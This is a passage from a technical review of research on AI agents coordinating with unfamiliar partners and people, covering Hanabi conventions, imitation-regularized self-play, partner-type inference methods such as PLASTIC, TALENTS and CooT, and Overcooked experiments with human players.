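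The same researchers also measured how much conventions contribute to the score by blocking them. They prevented level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays one turn later, so the hint kept its meaning and they mainly lost time. In a second test, the researchers blocked eight narrower kinds of play. The losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, because the agents could no longer substitute one for another. It is therefore hard to tell from a score which conventions a team depends on.

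### Partners who mean less by their hints

An agent that reads extra meaning into hints can do badly when its partner's hints carry none. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 agents with level 1 agents, the pairs averaged 19.33 points, compared with 21.09 for level 1 agents paired with their own copies. The level 5 agents still played cards immediately after colour hints, and 13.3% of those plays failed, compared with about 1% with a level 5 partner.

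People have similar trouble. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games from an earlier experiment, in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based programs. Outer gives informative hints without planning what the person should do next. Intentional and Full choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, and Full also interprets the person's hints as signals.

People took about the same literal risk with all three programs. The predicted failure rate of the cards they chose was between 38% and 41%. The actual rate was 14.4% with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the other programs also appeared when comparing the same person's games with different partners.

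The contrast was even larger for cards that no hint had touched. Between human partners on hanab.live, 22.3% of these plays failed, compared with 68.5% predicted from the hints' literal meaning. In the games with the three programs, 84.3% failed, compared with a predicted 72.2%. The two groups contained different people, so part of the contrast may come from training and experience. Still, an agent whose hints have only literal meaning cannot count on people to take them literally.

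### Adding a little imitation to self-play

Before joining an established group, an agent could learn the group's conventions from recordings of how its members behave. It may need very few recordings. In the ten-lever game, a newcomer only needs to see one member of a settled group pull the fourth lever to know that it should pull that lever too.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, extended this idea to games with too many possible conventions to list. They assume that the group is already in equilibrium, meaning that each member's policy is a best response to the others'. The agent trains in self-play as usual, with an extra term that rewards agreement with the recordings. In simplified form, it looks for the policy π that maximises

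J(π, π) + λ Σ log π(a | s)

The first term is the return in self-play. The sum covers every recorded situation s and the action a that a group member took there, and λ sets the weight given to the recordings. Early in training, the agents move towards the group's convention because of the recordings. They then learn through self-play what to do in the situations that nobody recorded.

The first experiment was a traffic game in which ten agents drove around a grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs with ordinary self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a newcomer with the added imitation term and placed it among nine agents from an existing group. The newcomer learned the group's side of the road from 20 recorded actions, two from each member of the group.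 An agent trained only to copy those 20 actions could not drive well.

In the second experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols, and agents from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. Copying alone worked for the speaker, whose task is to look up a symbol, but failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn how to move. With the combined method, a fairly small number of recordings was enough for either role.

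The third experiment tested a convention that self-play almost never finds. Two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting the stag alone earned nothing, so agents that began by acting at random soon stopped trying, and none of the ordinary self-play runs ended in joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich created hunting partners by temporarily changing the rewards, then recorded their play. New agents given a moderate number of these recordings often learned to hunt, and on average they scored higher than agents that had trained together without recordings.

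All the partners in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had trained them to equilibrium. People make mistakes and often disagree about the convention. The method also requires the agent to know the reward. Twenty actions can identify a traffic convention because the agent already knows that it should avoid collisions and reach goals, which leaves only two sensible ways to drive. An assistant that does not know what a person wants would have more possibilities to consider, because it would have to infer both the goal and the convention from the same recordings.

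### Staying close to recorded human play

With a larger collection of human games, a designer can build a simulated person for an agent to practise with. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked by training a model to copy recorded human actions, a method called behaviour cloning. They then used reinforcement learning to find a best response to the clone.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) identified two weaknesses in this approach. Clones often play worse than the people they copy, so an agent that practises with one does not learn to work with strong players. The agent may also learn odd moves that draw good responses from the clone but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. The clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself,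 while an agent trained to score as highly as possible with the clone averaged 23.19. The researchers took such a high score with a mediocre partner as a sign that the agent might be exploiting the clone's peculiarities.

Their alternative has three steps, all of which hold the agent close to human play. The first improves the model of the human. A search program estimates the value Q(a) of each action a by simulating the rest of the game, and then chooses an action with probability proportional to

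π_clone(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The program mostly does what the clone would do if λ is large, and favours whatever the search rates highest if λ is small. Suppose the clone chooses action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the search values B one point higher. The probability of B rises only to 22% at λ = 10, but to 40% at λ = 1. By varying λ, Hu and colleagues generated games by simulated players of different skill who still played in a recognisably human way, then trained a new model on these games. Depending on the skill setting, the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points when paired with a copy of itself.

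In the second step, the agent learns a best response to this improved model, but reinforcement learning does not simply pick the action with the highest value. It picks the action that maximises

Q(a) + λ log π_clone(a)

The second term is a penalty that is larger for actions a person is less likely to take. Hu and colleagues set λ to only 0.1 here, so the penalty mostly matters when actions have nearly equal value. An agent can still make a strange move if the benefit is large enough.

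In the third step, during the game, the agent runs a short search before each move, mainly to catch serious mistakes in situations that never came up in training. Otherwise it stays close to the policy from the second step.

### Tests with experts and non-experts

Hu and colleagues tested this agent with 56 players recruited through social media, board game forums and Hanabi groups. Each played three games in random order: one with the new agent, one with a best response to an ordinary clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The platform hid everyone's identity behind random usernames, and both agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were agents.

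The table shows average scores, with the players grouped by how they rated their own skill.

| Players | With a human expert | With the best response to a clone | With the three-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

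Beginners and intermediate players did better with either agent than with a human expert, while experts did best with each other. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts find one another predictable because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Those conventions are of little use with a beginner who doesn't know them. The agents had learned from a broad population whose games averaged a score of 15.88, so they were better suited to ordinary players than to experts.

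The agents' lead over human experts is uncertain because the overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the subgroup results are less precise still. The experiment also could not show which of the two agents was better. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second one, in which experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the agents and knowing which was which. The experts averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the three-step agent, and 31.9% of those games were perfect. With the ordinary best response, they averaged 21.21 points over 111 games, of which 22.5% were perfect. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 for the scores and p = 0.058 for perfect games). The researchers had no budget to test the three steps separately, so the source of any improvement is unknown.

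### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Experiments like these are expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević and colleagues designed their 2025 challenge as a cheaper test, in which every agent plays Hanabi with the same simulated people. They built these human proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, and made two for each number of players.

Each proxy began as a clone. It then improved through reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. The quantity that training minimises is

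(1 − λ) L + λ D(π_clone, π)

L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the policy π gets better at the game. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π's action probabilities match the clone's and grows as they differ more. λ was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies.

This training mostly eliminated games that scored zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, because a single unusual position could disrupt their play. The finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games, and averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

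Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. The proxies cooperated well with the original clones and predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones did. They also gave hints about as often as people and had about as much information on the cards they played. Agents trained without the penalty but with the same other settings soon played badly even with their own copies, and they cooperated poorly with both the proxies and the clones.

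The proxies run on the organisers' server so nobody can train against them. Entrants register an experiment in advance and get one set of 1,000 games. They may train on 3,079 released human games, 1,858 of them for two players. The table gives the main two-player results from the leaderboard that Dizdarević and colleagues published with the challenge. The last column shows how badly each method predicted moves in unseen human games, so lower is better.

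| Method | Human games used in training | Average score with the proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play, which trains with many simulated partners | None | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the clone | Released games | 12.76 | 0.96 |
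| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone alone | Released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| Proxies with their own copies | Full collection | 22.76 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning scored higher than any other method limited to the released games, although it used none of them. So with little data, learning to play sensibly without knowing the group's conventions worked better than trying to learn them. With the full collection, the best response to a clone nearly matched the proxies' scores with their own copies. This comparison favours the best response, because the clone it practised with learned from the same games as the proxies.

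Predicting people and cooperating with them are different skills. The clone trained on the released games predicted human moves best among the methods with limited data, yet it averaged only 2.12 points. The best response to that clone predicted human moves very poorly but averaged 19.41. A good partner has to respond well to what a person does, even in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't have to move as a person would.

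Dizdarević and colleagues had not tested the proxies in live games with people, which they describe as the ultimate validation. Until someone does, a high score on the challenge shows only that an agent works well with these models of hanab.live players.

### What clones leave out

The checks on the proxies mostly compare averages, and a clone can match people on average while missing their rarer conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games and had it play with a level 5 off-belief agent. The clone learned the common convention of playing a card immediately after a colour hint. When the newest card had just received the hint, the clone's gap was +59.9 percentage points, slightly above the level 5 agent's.

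After a colour hint about other cards, however, the clone's gap was −5.7 percentage points, compared with +61.3 for people. When the clone played its newest card without any hint about that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time, and the gap was −32.0, compared with +48.8 for people. The clone had learned that people sometimes play cards they have had no hint about, but it had not learned when they do so.

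The partner could explain part of this, since level 5 agents rarely give finesse hints. As a control, Fukushima and Puphal trained a second clone in the same way on games between level 5 agents. With the same partner and the same amount of data as the human clone, it kept most of the level 5 agents' conventions. The human clone seems to have lost the conventions that appear too rarely in its data. Each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1% of the cards people play in the released games.

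More data may solve the problem, since clones of level 5 became steadily more faithful as the number of training games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. The challenge's proxies were trained on far more games and then with reinforcement learning, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them, so it is unknown whether they respond correctly to a finesse. If they don't, an agent that does cannot score higher for it on the leaderboard.

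### Turning norms into explicit rules

Another way to use human data is to work out why some encounters go well and give the agent the answer as a rule. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. A round lasts about six seconds, so the players have to use their movements alone to settle who goes first.

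Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people, who did not know whom they were playing with. By comparing high-scoring rounds with low-scoring ones, they arrived at three principles:

- The outcome should become predictable early. The researchers measured this with a network that estimated, at each moment, the chances that the pedestrian would go first, the car would go first, or the two would collide.
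- One player should claim priority while the other yields. Rounds went badly when both pressed ahead or both held back.
- The player with the advantage should usually go first. An advantage could be a shorter distance or a higher starting speed, and the car also had a slight claim because its driver had less to lose in a collision.

The team wrote these principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play in real time, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They did the same for three other sets of instructions: a plain description of the game, advice to infer the other player's intention, and advice to prioritize avoiding a collision over crossing first. Twenty-four new participants then played 72 rounds each, divided equally among the four networks. The researchers had told them that partners were assigned as in the first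 experiment, so the participants did not know that every partner was a network.

The two players' combined score was nearly four times as high with the network based on the three principles as with the plain version, and 43% higher than the average for pairs of people in the original recordings. The participants' own scores were also higher with this network than with any other.

Much of the advantage over human pairs probably came from avoiding collisions, since the network that put safety first scored about 28% above the human pairs and only 11% below the network with the three principles. The human scores also came from different participants in an earlier experiment, so comparisons with them are less reliable than comparisons among the four networks, because every participant played with all four.

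Yang and colleagues also trained four networks to copy the recorded human decisions directly. In simulated games, none did as well as the network with the three principles. The one trained only on the highest-scoring rounds did worse than those also trained on mediocre rounds, apparently because it had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. All four played only against other networks, so the experiment does not show how people would have fared with them.

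The third principle mattered most when a network played with a copy of itself. Two identical agents that both yield, or both press ahead, need some difference between them to decide who goes first, and here starting positions and penalties provided it. In this game, both players could see these differences and knew the scoring rules, and the researchers had already worked out which differences people respect. The network based each decision only on the previous second of movement, so it could not learn over several rounds that a particular person always waits.

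## Modelling a partner's behaviour during the task

An agent can predict its partner's next action from a record of the partner's past actions. But it may have to respond after seeing only a few actions, so most methods prepare some expectations about how partners behave in advance and use the partner's actions to choose among them.

### Choosing among known types

A type is one of a prepared set of hypotheses about how a partner behaves. It gives a probability for each action in each situation. Some researchers write types by hand as programs, and others learn them from data. Mirsky and colleagues mention one project that took its types from many students' submissions for an assignment.

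Before the task, the agent gives each type a prior probability, often the same for all. After each action, it multiplies a type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

P(k | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(k) × P(a₁ | k) × … × P(aₙ | k)

Here k is a type, a₁ to aₙ are the partner's actions so far, and ∝ stands for the rescaling.

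Suppose there are two types. Type A goes left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. The agent considers them equally likely at first, and then sees its partner go left, left and right:

- Type A: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064
- Type B: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315

The probability of type A is now 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.0315) = 0.67. The agent can use this to predict the next action. The chance that the partner goes left is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.635.

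Now suppose the agent has to choose a side at the same time as its partner. The pair earns 2 points if both go left, 1 point if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Going left is worth 2 × 0.635 = 1.27 points and going right is worth 0.365, so the agent goes left.

In a longer task, the agent also has to consider the later effects of its choices. It can plan during the task by simulating many possible futures in which its teammates act as their probable types would. Or it can prepare a good policy for each type in advance and pick one during the task. According to Mirsky and colleagues, planning suits teams with a new mix of members, because the agent can reason about each member's type separately. Prepared policies work better in large or continuous worlds, where there are too many futures to simulate.

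### Partners outside the set

Suppose the partner belongs to neither type and goes left half the time. Each pair of one left and one right multiplies the odds of A against B by (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.76. After 20 actions, half of them to the left, the agent gives type B a probability of 94%. After 100 such actions, that probability is over 99.999%.

Type B is wrong, although it is closer to the truth than type A. Bayes' rule only compares the types in the set with one another, so near-certainty about B does not mean that B predicts the partner well. The agent could detect this by checking its predictions. If the partner were type B, about 30 of the 100 actions would be to the left, and there would be 50 or more left actions in fewer than one run in 10,000.

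The type that predicts better can also lead to a worse decision. An agent that is certain of type B expects 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points from going left and 0.7 from going right, so it goes right. With the actual partner, it earns an average of 0.5 points. If it had been certain of type A, which is further from the truth, it would have gone left and earned an average of 1 point.

*Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, proposes a measure of how much an agent knows about its teammates' behaviour. The measure is 1 if the agent predicts the probability of every action correctly, 0 if it treats all actions as equally likely, and negative if its predictions are worse than that. An agent certain of type B would score about −0.10 with the partner who goes left half the time.

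Adding a third type that goes left half the time would solve the problem here, but a designer cannot list every way a person might behave. Suppose a Minecraft assistant models the person using only types that break blocks to correct mistakes. It would become confident in one of those types even if the person was breaking blocks to make windows.

### PLASTIC and robot soccer

Barrett and Stone (2015) applied the idea to simulated robot soccer in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*. Their method, PLASTIC-Policy, treats each team the agent has played with before as a type. When the agent joins a new team, it looks for the past team that the new one most resembles and plays as it learned to play with that team.

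The task was half-field offence, in which attackers try to score before the defenders capture the ball, the ball leaves that half of the field, or 50 seconds run out. In the small version, two attackers faced two defenders, including the goalkeeper. In the large version, four attackers faced five defenders. The agent controlled one attacker and could see the exact position and speed of every player and the ball.

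The other attackers came from seven soccer programs that outside developers had written without ad hoc teamwork in mind. Six had finished in the top eight of the 2013 RoboCup simulation competition, and the seventh was a basic program called agent2d.

The agent first practised with each past team and used the recordings in two ways. It learned a policy for choosing moves such as passing and dribbling with that team, and it kept examples of how the team behaved. On joining a new team, it repeated these steps:

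1. For each past team, it found the recorded situation most similar to the current one and looked up what had happened next.
2. It compared that outcome with what the new team had just done, and calculated how likely the past team would have been to do the same.
3. It updated the probability of each past team.
4. It followed the policy it had learned with the most probable one.

Barrett and Stone also considered a simpler approach, in which the agent would try each policy for a whole attack and count the goals. But whether an attack ends in a goal depends heavily on chance, so the agent might need many attacks to find the best policy. Watching how teammates move provides evidence at every step.

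They did not use Bayes' rule for the update, because a single wrong prediction can reduce the probability of a type to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. The household robot described by Puig and colleagues can rule out a person's true goal in the same way. PLASTIC-Policy instead multiplies the weight of each type k by

1 − η (1 − P(a | k))

where P(a | k) is the probability that the type gave to the observed action and η is 0.1. Even an action that a type had ruled out costs it only 10% of its weight.

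In the left-right example, this update gives type A a probability of 51% after the partner goes left, left and right, compared with 67% under Bayes' rule. With the partner who goes left half the time, the agent remains undecided and still gives type A a probability of 49% after 100 actions. However, the agent learns more slowly when one of the types is correct. If a partner of type A goes left in 16 of 20 actions, Bayes' rule makes the agent more than 99.99% certain of A, while this update reaches only 65%.

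Barrett and colleagues later combined PLASTIC-Policy with PLASTIC-Model, which learns models of past teammates and uses them to plan. They tested the approach with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and with the seven soccer teams. In both tasks, the agent adapted quickly by finding and using similarities between its current and past teammates.

The method relies on such similarities, which the researchers did nothing to ensure, so the result is more convincing than if they had designed the partners themselves. Still, all the soccer programs were made for the same simulated game, and two of the seven, agent2d and Helios, came from the same developers. A first-time human player might not resemble any of them.

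### Identifying a team from a partial view

A household robot rarely has the complete view that the soccer agent had. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced the explicit calculation with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives the agent's last action and latest partial observation, and produces a probability for each known combination of team and task. It never receives the full state of the world or the teammates' actions, even in training.

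To train the network, an agent plays with each combination and labels the recordings accordingly. It also learns a good policy for each combination. During the task, the agent mixes these policies in proportion to their probabilities:

π(a) = Σ pₖ πₖ(a)

This is simpler than planning, but it can lose points. In the left-right game, the best response to type A is to go left and to type B is to go right. After the moves left, left and right, an agent that mixed the two responses would go left only 67% of the time and earn an expected 0.97 points. Always going left would earn an expected 1.27.

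Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in a foraging game and a predator-prey game. The agent saw only a 5 × 5 area of a grid world with up to about 970,000 possible states. An earlier method needed a hand-built table of every state, which limited it to 4,831 states, and could take up to 12 hours to work out a policy for one team and task. RecBayes identified the known teams and tasks effectively and helped the teams finish.

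The network's ability to identify the task is relevant to assistance, where the goal is also unknown. But the researchers deliberately excluded new teams and new tasks. The network must divide all its probability among the combinations in its training data, so its output cannot show that a partner matches none of them.

### Learned strategies and partners who change

A designer can train a neural network to summarise a partner's history as a short list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of using a list of types. Partners who behave alike should have similar embeddings, and a new partner's embedding can fall between those of two familiar partners. The agent's policy then takes the embedding as an additional input.

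In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined embeddings with types in a method called TALENTS. They trained a network on recordings of simulated cooks in a version of Overcooked to produce embeddings that helped predict what a cook would do next. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trained an agent to adjust its actions to each cluster.

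During the game, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. If a cluster gave the observed action probability p, its loss is −log p. The agent updates the weight w of each cluster in two steps:

- It multiplies w by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If η is 1, this is Bayes' rule.
- It then replaces each weight with (1 − α) w + α/K, where K is the number of clusters and α is a small number.

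The second step, called fixed share, keeps every strategy above a minimum weight, which helps the agent adapt if the partner changes. Suppose a partner behaves like type A for 100 actions and then like type B. Under Bayes' rule alone, the agent needs about 90 more actions on average before it favours B, because the new evidence has to outweigh all the old evidence. With fixed share and α = 0.02, it typically needs fewer than ten.

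Li and colleagues tested this by switching the partner halfway through a game. A version without fixed share kept identifying the new partner as the original one, and its score dropped in the second half. The full method performed much better after the switch.

TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens in ordinary games with unfamiliar simulated partners. GAMMA, an agent that trains with generated partners but does not identify strategies in this way, averaged 323. A single policy trained with a whole population of partners averaged 195. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, however, that single policy scored 70 and TALENTS scored 28. Li and colleagues suggest that this kitchen requires a rigid division of work, so adapting to a wide range of strategies is of little use there.

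The evaluation also included 119 people recruited online, who played a four-minute round with each of the three agents. TALENTS earned significantly higher scores than both alternatives. The human experiment did not include the version without fixed share, so it does not show how much the ability to track changes helped.

Li and colleagues argue that fixed share limits the damage when a partner uses a completely new strategy, because at worst the agent will respond to the closest strategy it knows. But the algorithm measures closeness by how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions, and the left-right game shows that the cluster that predicts best does not always lead the agent to the best available response.

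### Combining policies without identifying the partner

*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) presents GPAT, a method that chooses actions without identifying the agent's partners. GPAT starts with a collection of policies, each trained with a different team. It estimates the return each policy would get by taking each available action now, then takes the action with the highest estimate from any policy. The agent can therefore use what it learned with different teams at different moments.

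These estimates can mislead the agent because they assume that its teammates are still the original ones. A policy trained with a fast forager may predict a high team score whatever the agent does. GPAT reduces this problem by estimating the agent's own contribution, called the difference reward. This is the actual team reward minus the expected team reward if the agent had acted in its usual way while its teammates' actions stayed the same. If a teammate picks up an apple on the far side of the field, the agent gets no credit for it.

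When a single agent faces a new reward in an unchanged world, the basic technique is mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as every policy it combines. This guarantee no longer holds with new teammates, because they change how the world responds. Nigam and colleagues still report successful cooperation with new teams in foraging, predator-prey and Overcooked, and also demonstrated the method on physical robots.

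GPAT does not need to observe its partner before acting, so it can act sensibly from the first step, but it also does not learn from what the partner does. Even if a person has waited at the same doorway ten times, the agent will act as it did the first time unless the current state contains a record of those encounters.

### Estimating what a partner can do

Most of these methods describe how a partner behaves in one task, and that description may be useless in the next. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, model the partner's abilities instead. Suppose a person leaves a heavy box for a household robot to carry. They may prefer to do something else, or they may be unable to lift it. If they can't lift it, the robot should expect them to be unable to lift other heavy objects too.

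The method, CE-CM, represents a partner as a list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the partner can do a particular thing. After a task, the agent samples possible lists and plans how two people with those abilities would have completed the task together. It compares each plan with what happened and gives more weight to the lists whose plans match. It then uses what it has inferred about the partner to divide the work in the next task, even if the goal is different.

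In simulated household tasks, the method identified the partner's abilities after a few tasks and assigned fewer impossible jobs. People's abilities were harder to estimate, because people often solve a task in a way the planner would not choose. Someone who took an unusual route around the kitchen could seem unable to take the shorter one. A second version, CE-CM-Div, therefore compares the person's behaviour with a varied set of plans for each list of abilities. Tisnikar and colleagues tested both versions on 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, and the second gave substantially better estimates. The people were not playing with the agent during this analysis, so it does not show whether better estimates would have improved cooperation.

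The method also assumes that both partners know the goal. Otherwise, the robot would have to consider a third explanation for the box, that the person may not want it moved.

### Learning from the record of play

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to partners. Its network receives the current situation and recordings of the last five games with the same partner, and outputs the agent's next action. It needs no list of partner types and no separate embedding.

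The training data came from 36 pairs of simulated players. In a typical pair, one player had hidden preferences, such as liking to pick up onions or disliking standing still, and the other had learned the best response to that player. The network learned to predict the second player's actions. Wang and colleagues drew the current situation from a different part of the data than the recorded games, so the network had to use the recording to work out how to respond to that partner instead of just continuing the recorded play.

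CooT averaged 68.8 points with new simulated partners in five Overcooked kitchens. HSP, the best of the agents trained by reinforcement learning with a varied population, averaged 56.2. Further training during the 50 test games raised HSP's average only to 56.3. Adding an embedding of past games to HSP reduced its average to 40.2, perhaps because the embedding preserved details that did not matter for coordination. Wang and colleagues also tested PLASTIC in Coordination Ring, where it averaged 19.4 points and CooT averaged 38.3.

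CooT improved over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with different preferences, CooT took one to six games to recover. It adds each game to its record only after the game ends, so it responds to changes more slowly than a method that updates its estimate after every action.

Wang and colleagues then recruited 36 people to play in Coordination Ring. Each person played eight rounds with each of four agents, without knowing which agent was which. The table compares the average scores with those from simulated partners in the same kitchen.

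| Agent | With simulated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| MEP, trained with a varied population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Clone of the best-response players | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| HSP, trained with partners who have hidden preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 |

Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Its lead in points is less certain, since the reported margins were ±9.5 for CooT and ±5.1 for MEP. Scores with simulated partners would have been a poor predictor of scores with people. HSP averaged the highest score with simulated partners and the lowest with people, while the clone came last in simulation but nearly matched MEP with people.

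Participants rated CooT only slightly above MEP for adaptivity, at 3.1 against 2.9. People also learn over eight rounds, so improving scores could reflect their adaptation as well as the agent's. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to test a version of CooT that played without its record of earlier games.

### New partners and new kinds of partner

Whether an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar partner depends on how unfamiliar the partner is. RecBayes only has to recognise teams it has trained with. CooT was tested in simulation with new partners, whose hidden preferences were new combinations of the same basic likes and dislikes. Even so, by one measure, these partners' choices differed more from those of the training partners than from random moves. A hand-written program or a person may be unfamiliar in a further sense, because their behaviour does not come from the process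 that produced the training partners.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, using a benchmark called ICRL4AHT. They used a newer version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only a 5 × 5 area, the recipe changes after each delivery, and wrong deliveries lose points. The agents trained on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners, all trained by reinforcement learning, and were then tested with partners that were hand-written programs.

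The test focused on two in-context methods. Algorithm Distillation learns from recordings of agents that gradually improve with a partner, in the hope that it will keep improving with a new one. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, on which CooT is based, learns to predict an expert's action from a sample of earlier play. The table gives average scores in six familiar kitchens for these methods and for an agent that acted at random.

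| Hand-written test partner | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does little without help | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Works only in its own area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Follows a fixed sequence of jobs | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Does the most useful job itself | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The scores depended far more on the partner than on the agent. A partner that could do the work alone earned most of the points, even when paired with an agent that moved at random. In two kitchens not used in training, the random agent had the highest average, 8.0 points, compared with 6.9 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and 2.6 for Algorithm Distillation.

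Each test lasted 100 games with the same partner, but scores barely rose between the first 20 games and the last 20. In some kitchens, the most capable partner already earned about 40 points with anyone, which left little room for improvement, but this does not explain the flat scores with the weaker partners. Jing and colleagues tried showing the agents their partner's actions, giving them longer records of play, enlarging the networks, and training them to maximise reward directly. None of these changes produced clear adaptation.

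The new kind of partner was only part of the difficulty. When Jing and colleagues used new partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, as the training partners had, scores were moderately better, but the agents still hardly improved from game to game. The contrast with CooT may also come from the restricted view, the changing recipes or the way the researchers prepared the training data, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

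People are a new kind of partner for an agent trained only with simulated ones, so it is encouraging that TALENTS and CooT both scored higher on average than the alternatives in tests with people. But neither test compared the same agent with and without its ability to adapt, so much of the advantage could have come from a policy that suited most people from the start.

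## Training with many simulated partners

An agent that learns by trial and error may need ten million to several billion steps of practice, far more than people can provide, so most of its training partners have to be simulated. Much of the research with Overcooked has been about which simulated partners prepare an agent to work with people.

### Practising with a copy of a person

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of training partner. One agent practised with copies of itself, another trained in a population of three agents, and the third practised with a clone trained on recorded human play. The recordings came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and only 12 to 17 per kitchen were usable. The researchers used half of them to train the third agent's partner and the other half to train a second clone, which stood in for a human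 in tests.

The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners but much worse with the human proxy, often no better than a clone would have in their place. The agent trained with a clone scored much higher with the proxy than they did.

To test the agents with people, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers aged 20 to 59 and told them they would play with an AI. Each person played in all five kitchens with the same kind of agent, for about a minute per game. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01).

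The result depends partly on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many of them because the person had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, so they stood waiting for the person to serve a soup from it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if everyone would go in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots, and it sometimes led and sometimes followed.

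The differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people can learn an agent's habits and work around them. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same path, even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. A cloned proxy cannot learn this, so testing with one may exaggerate how badly an inflexible agent would do with people.

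Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for their results. A clone behaves more erratically than a fully trained agent, so its partner encounters a wider range of situations, which might make the partner more robust even if the clone did not resemble a person. They thought this unlikely because training in a population had not helped, but their population had only three members.

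### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained agents without any human recordings, using a large and varied set of simulated partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, works as follows:

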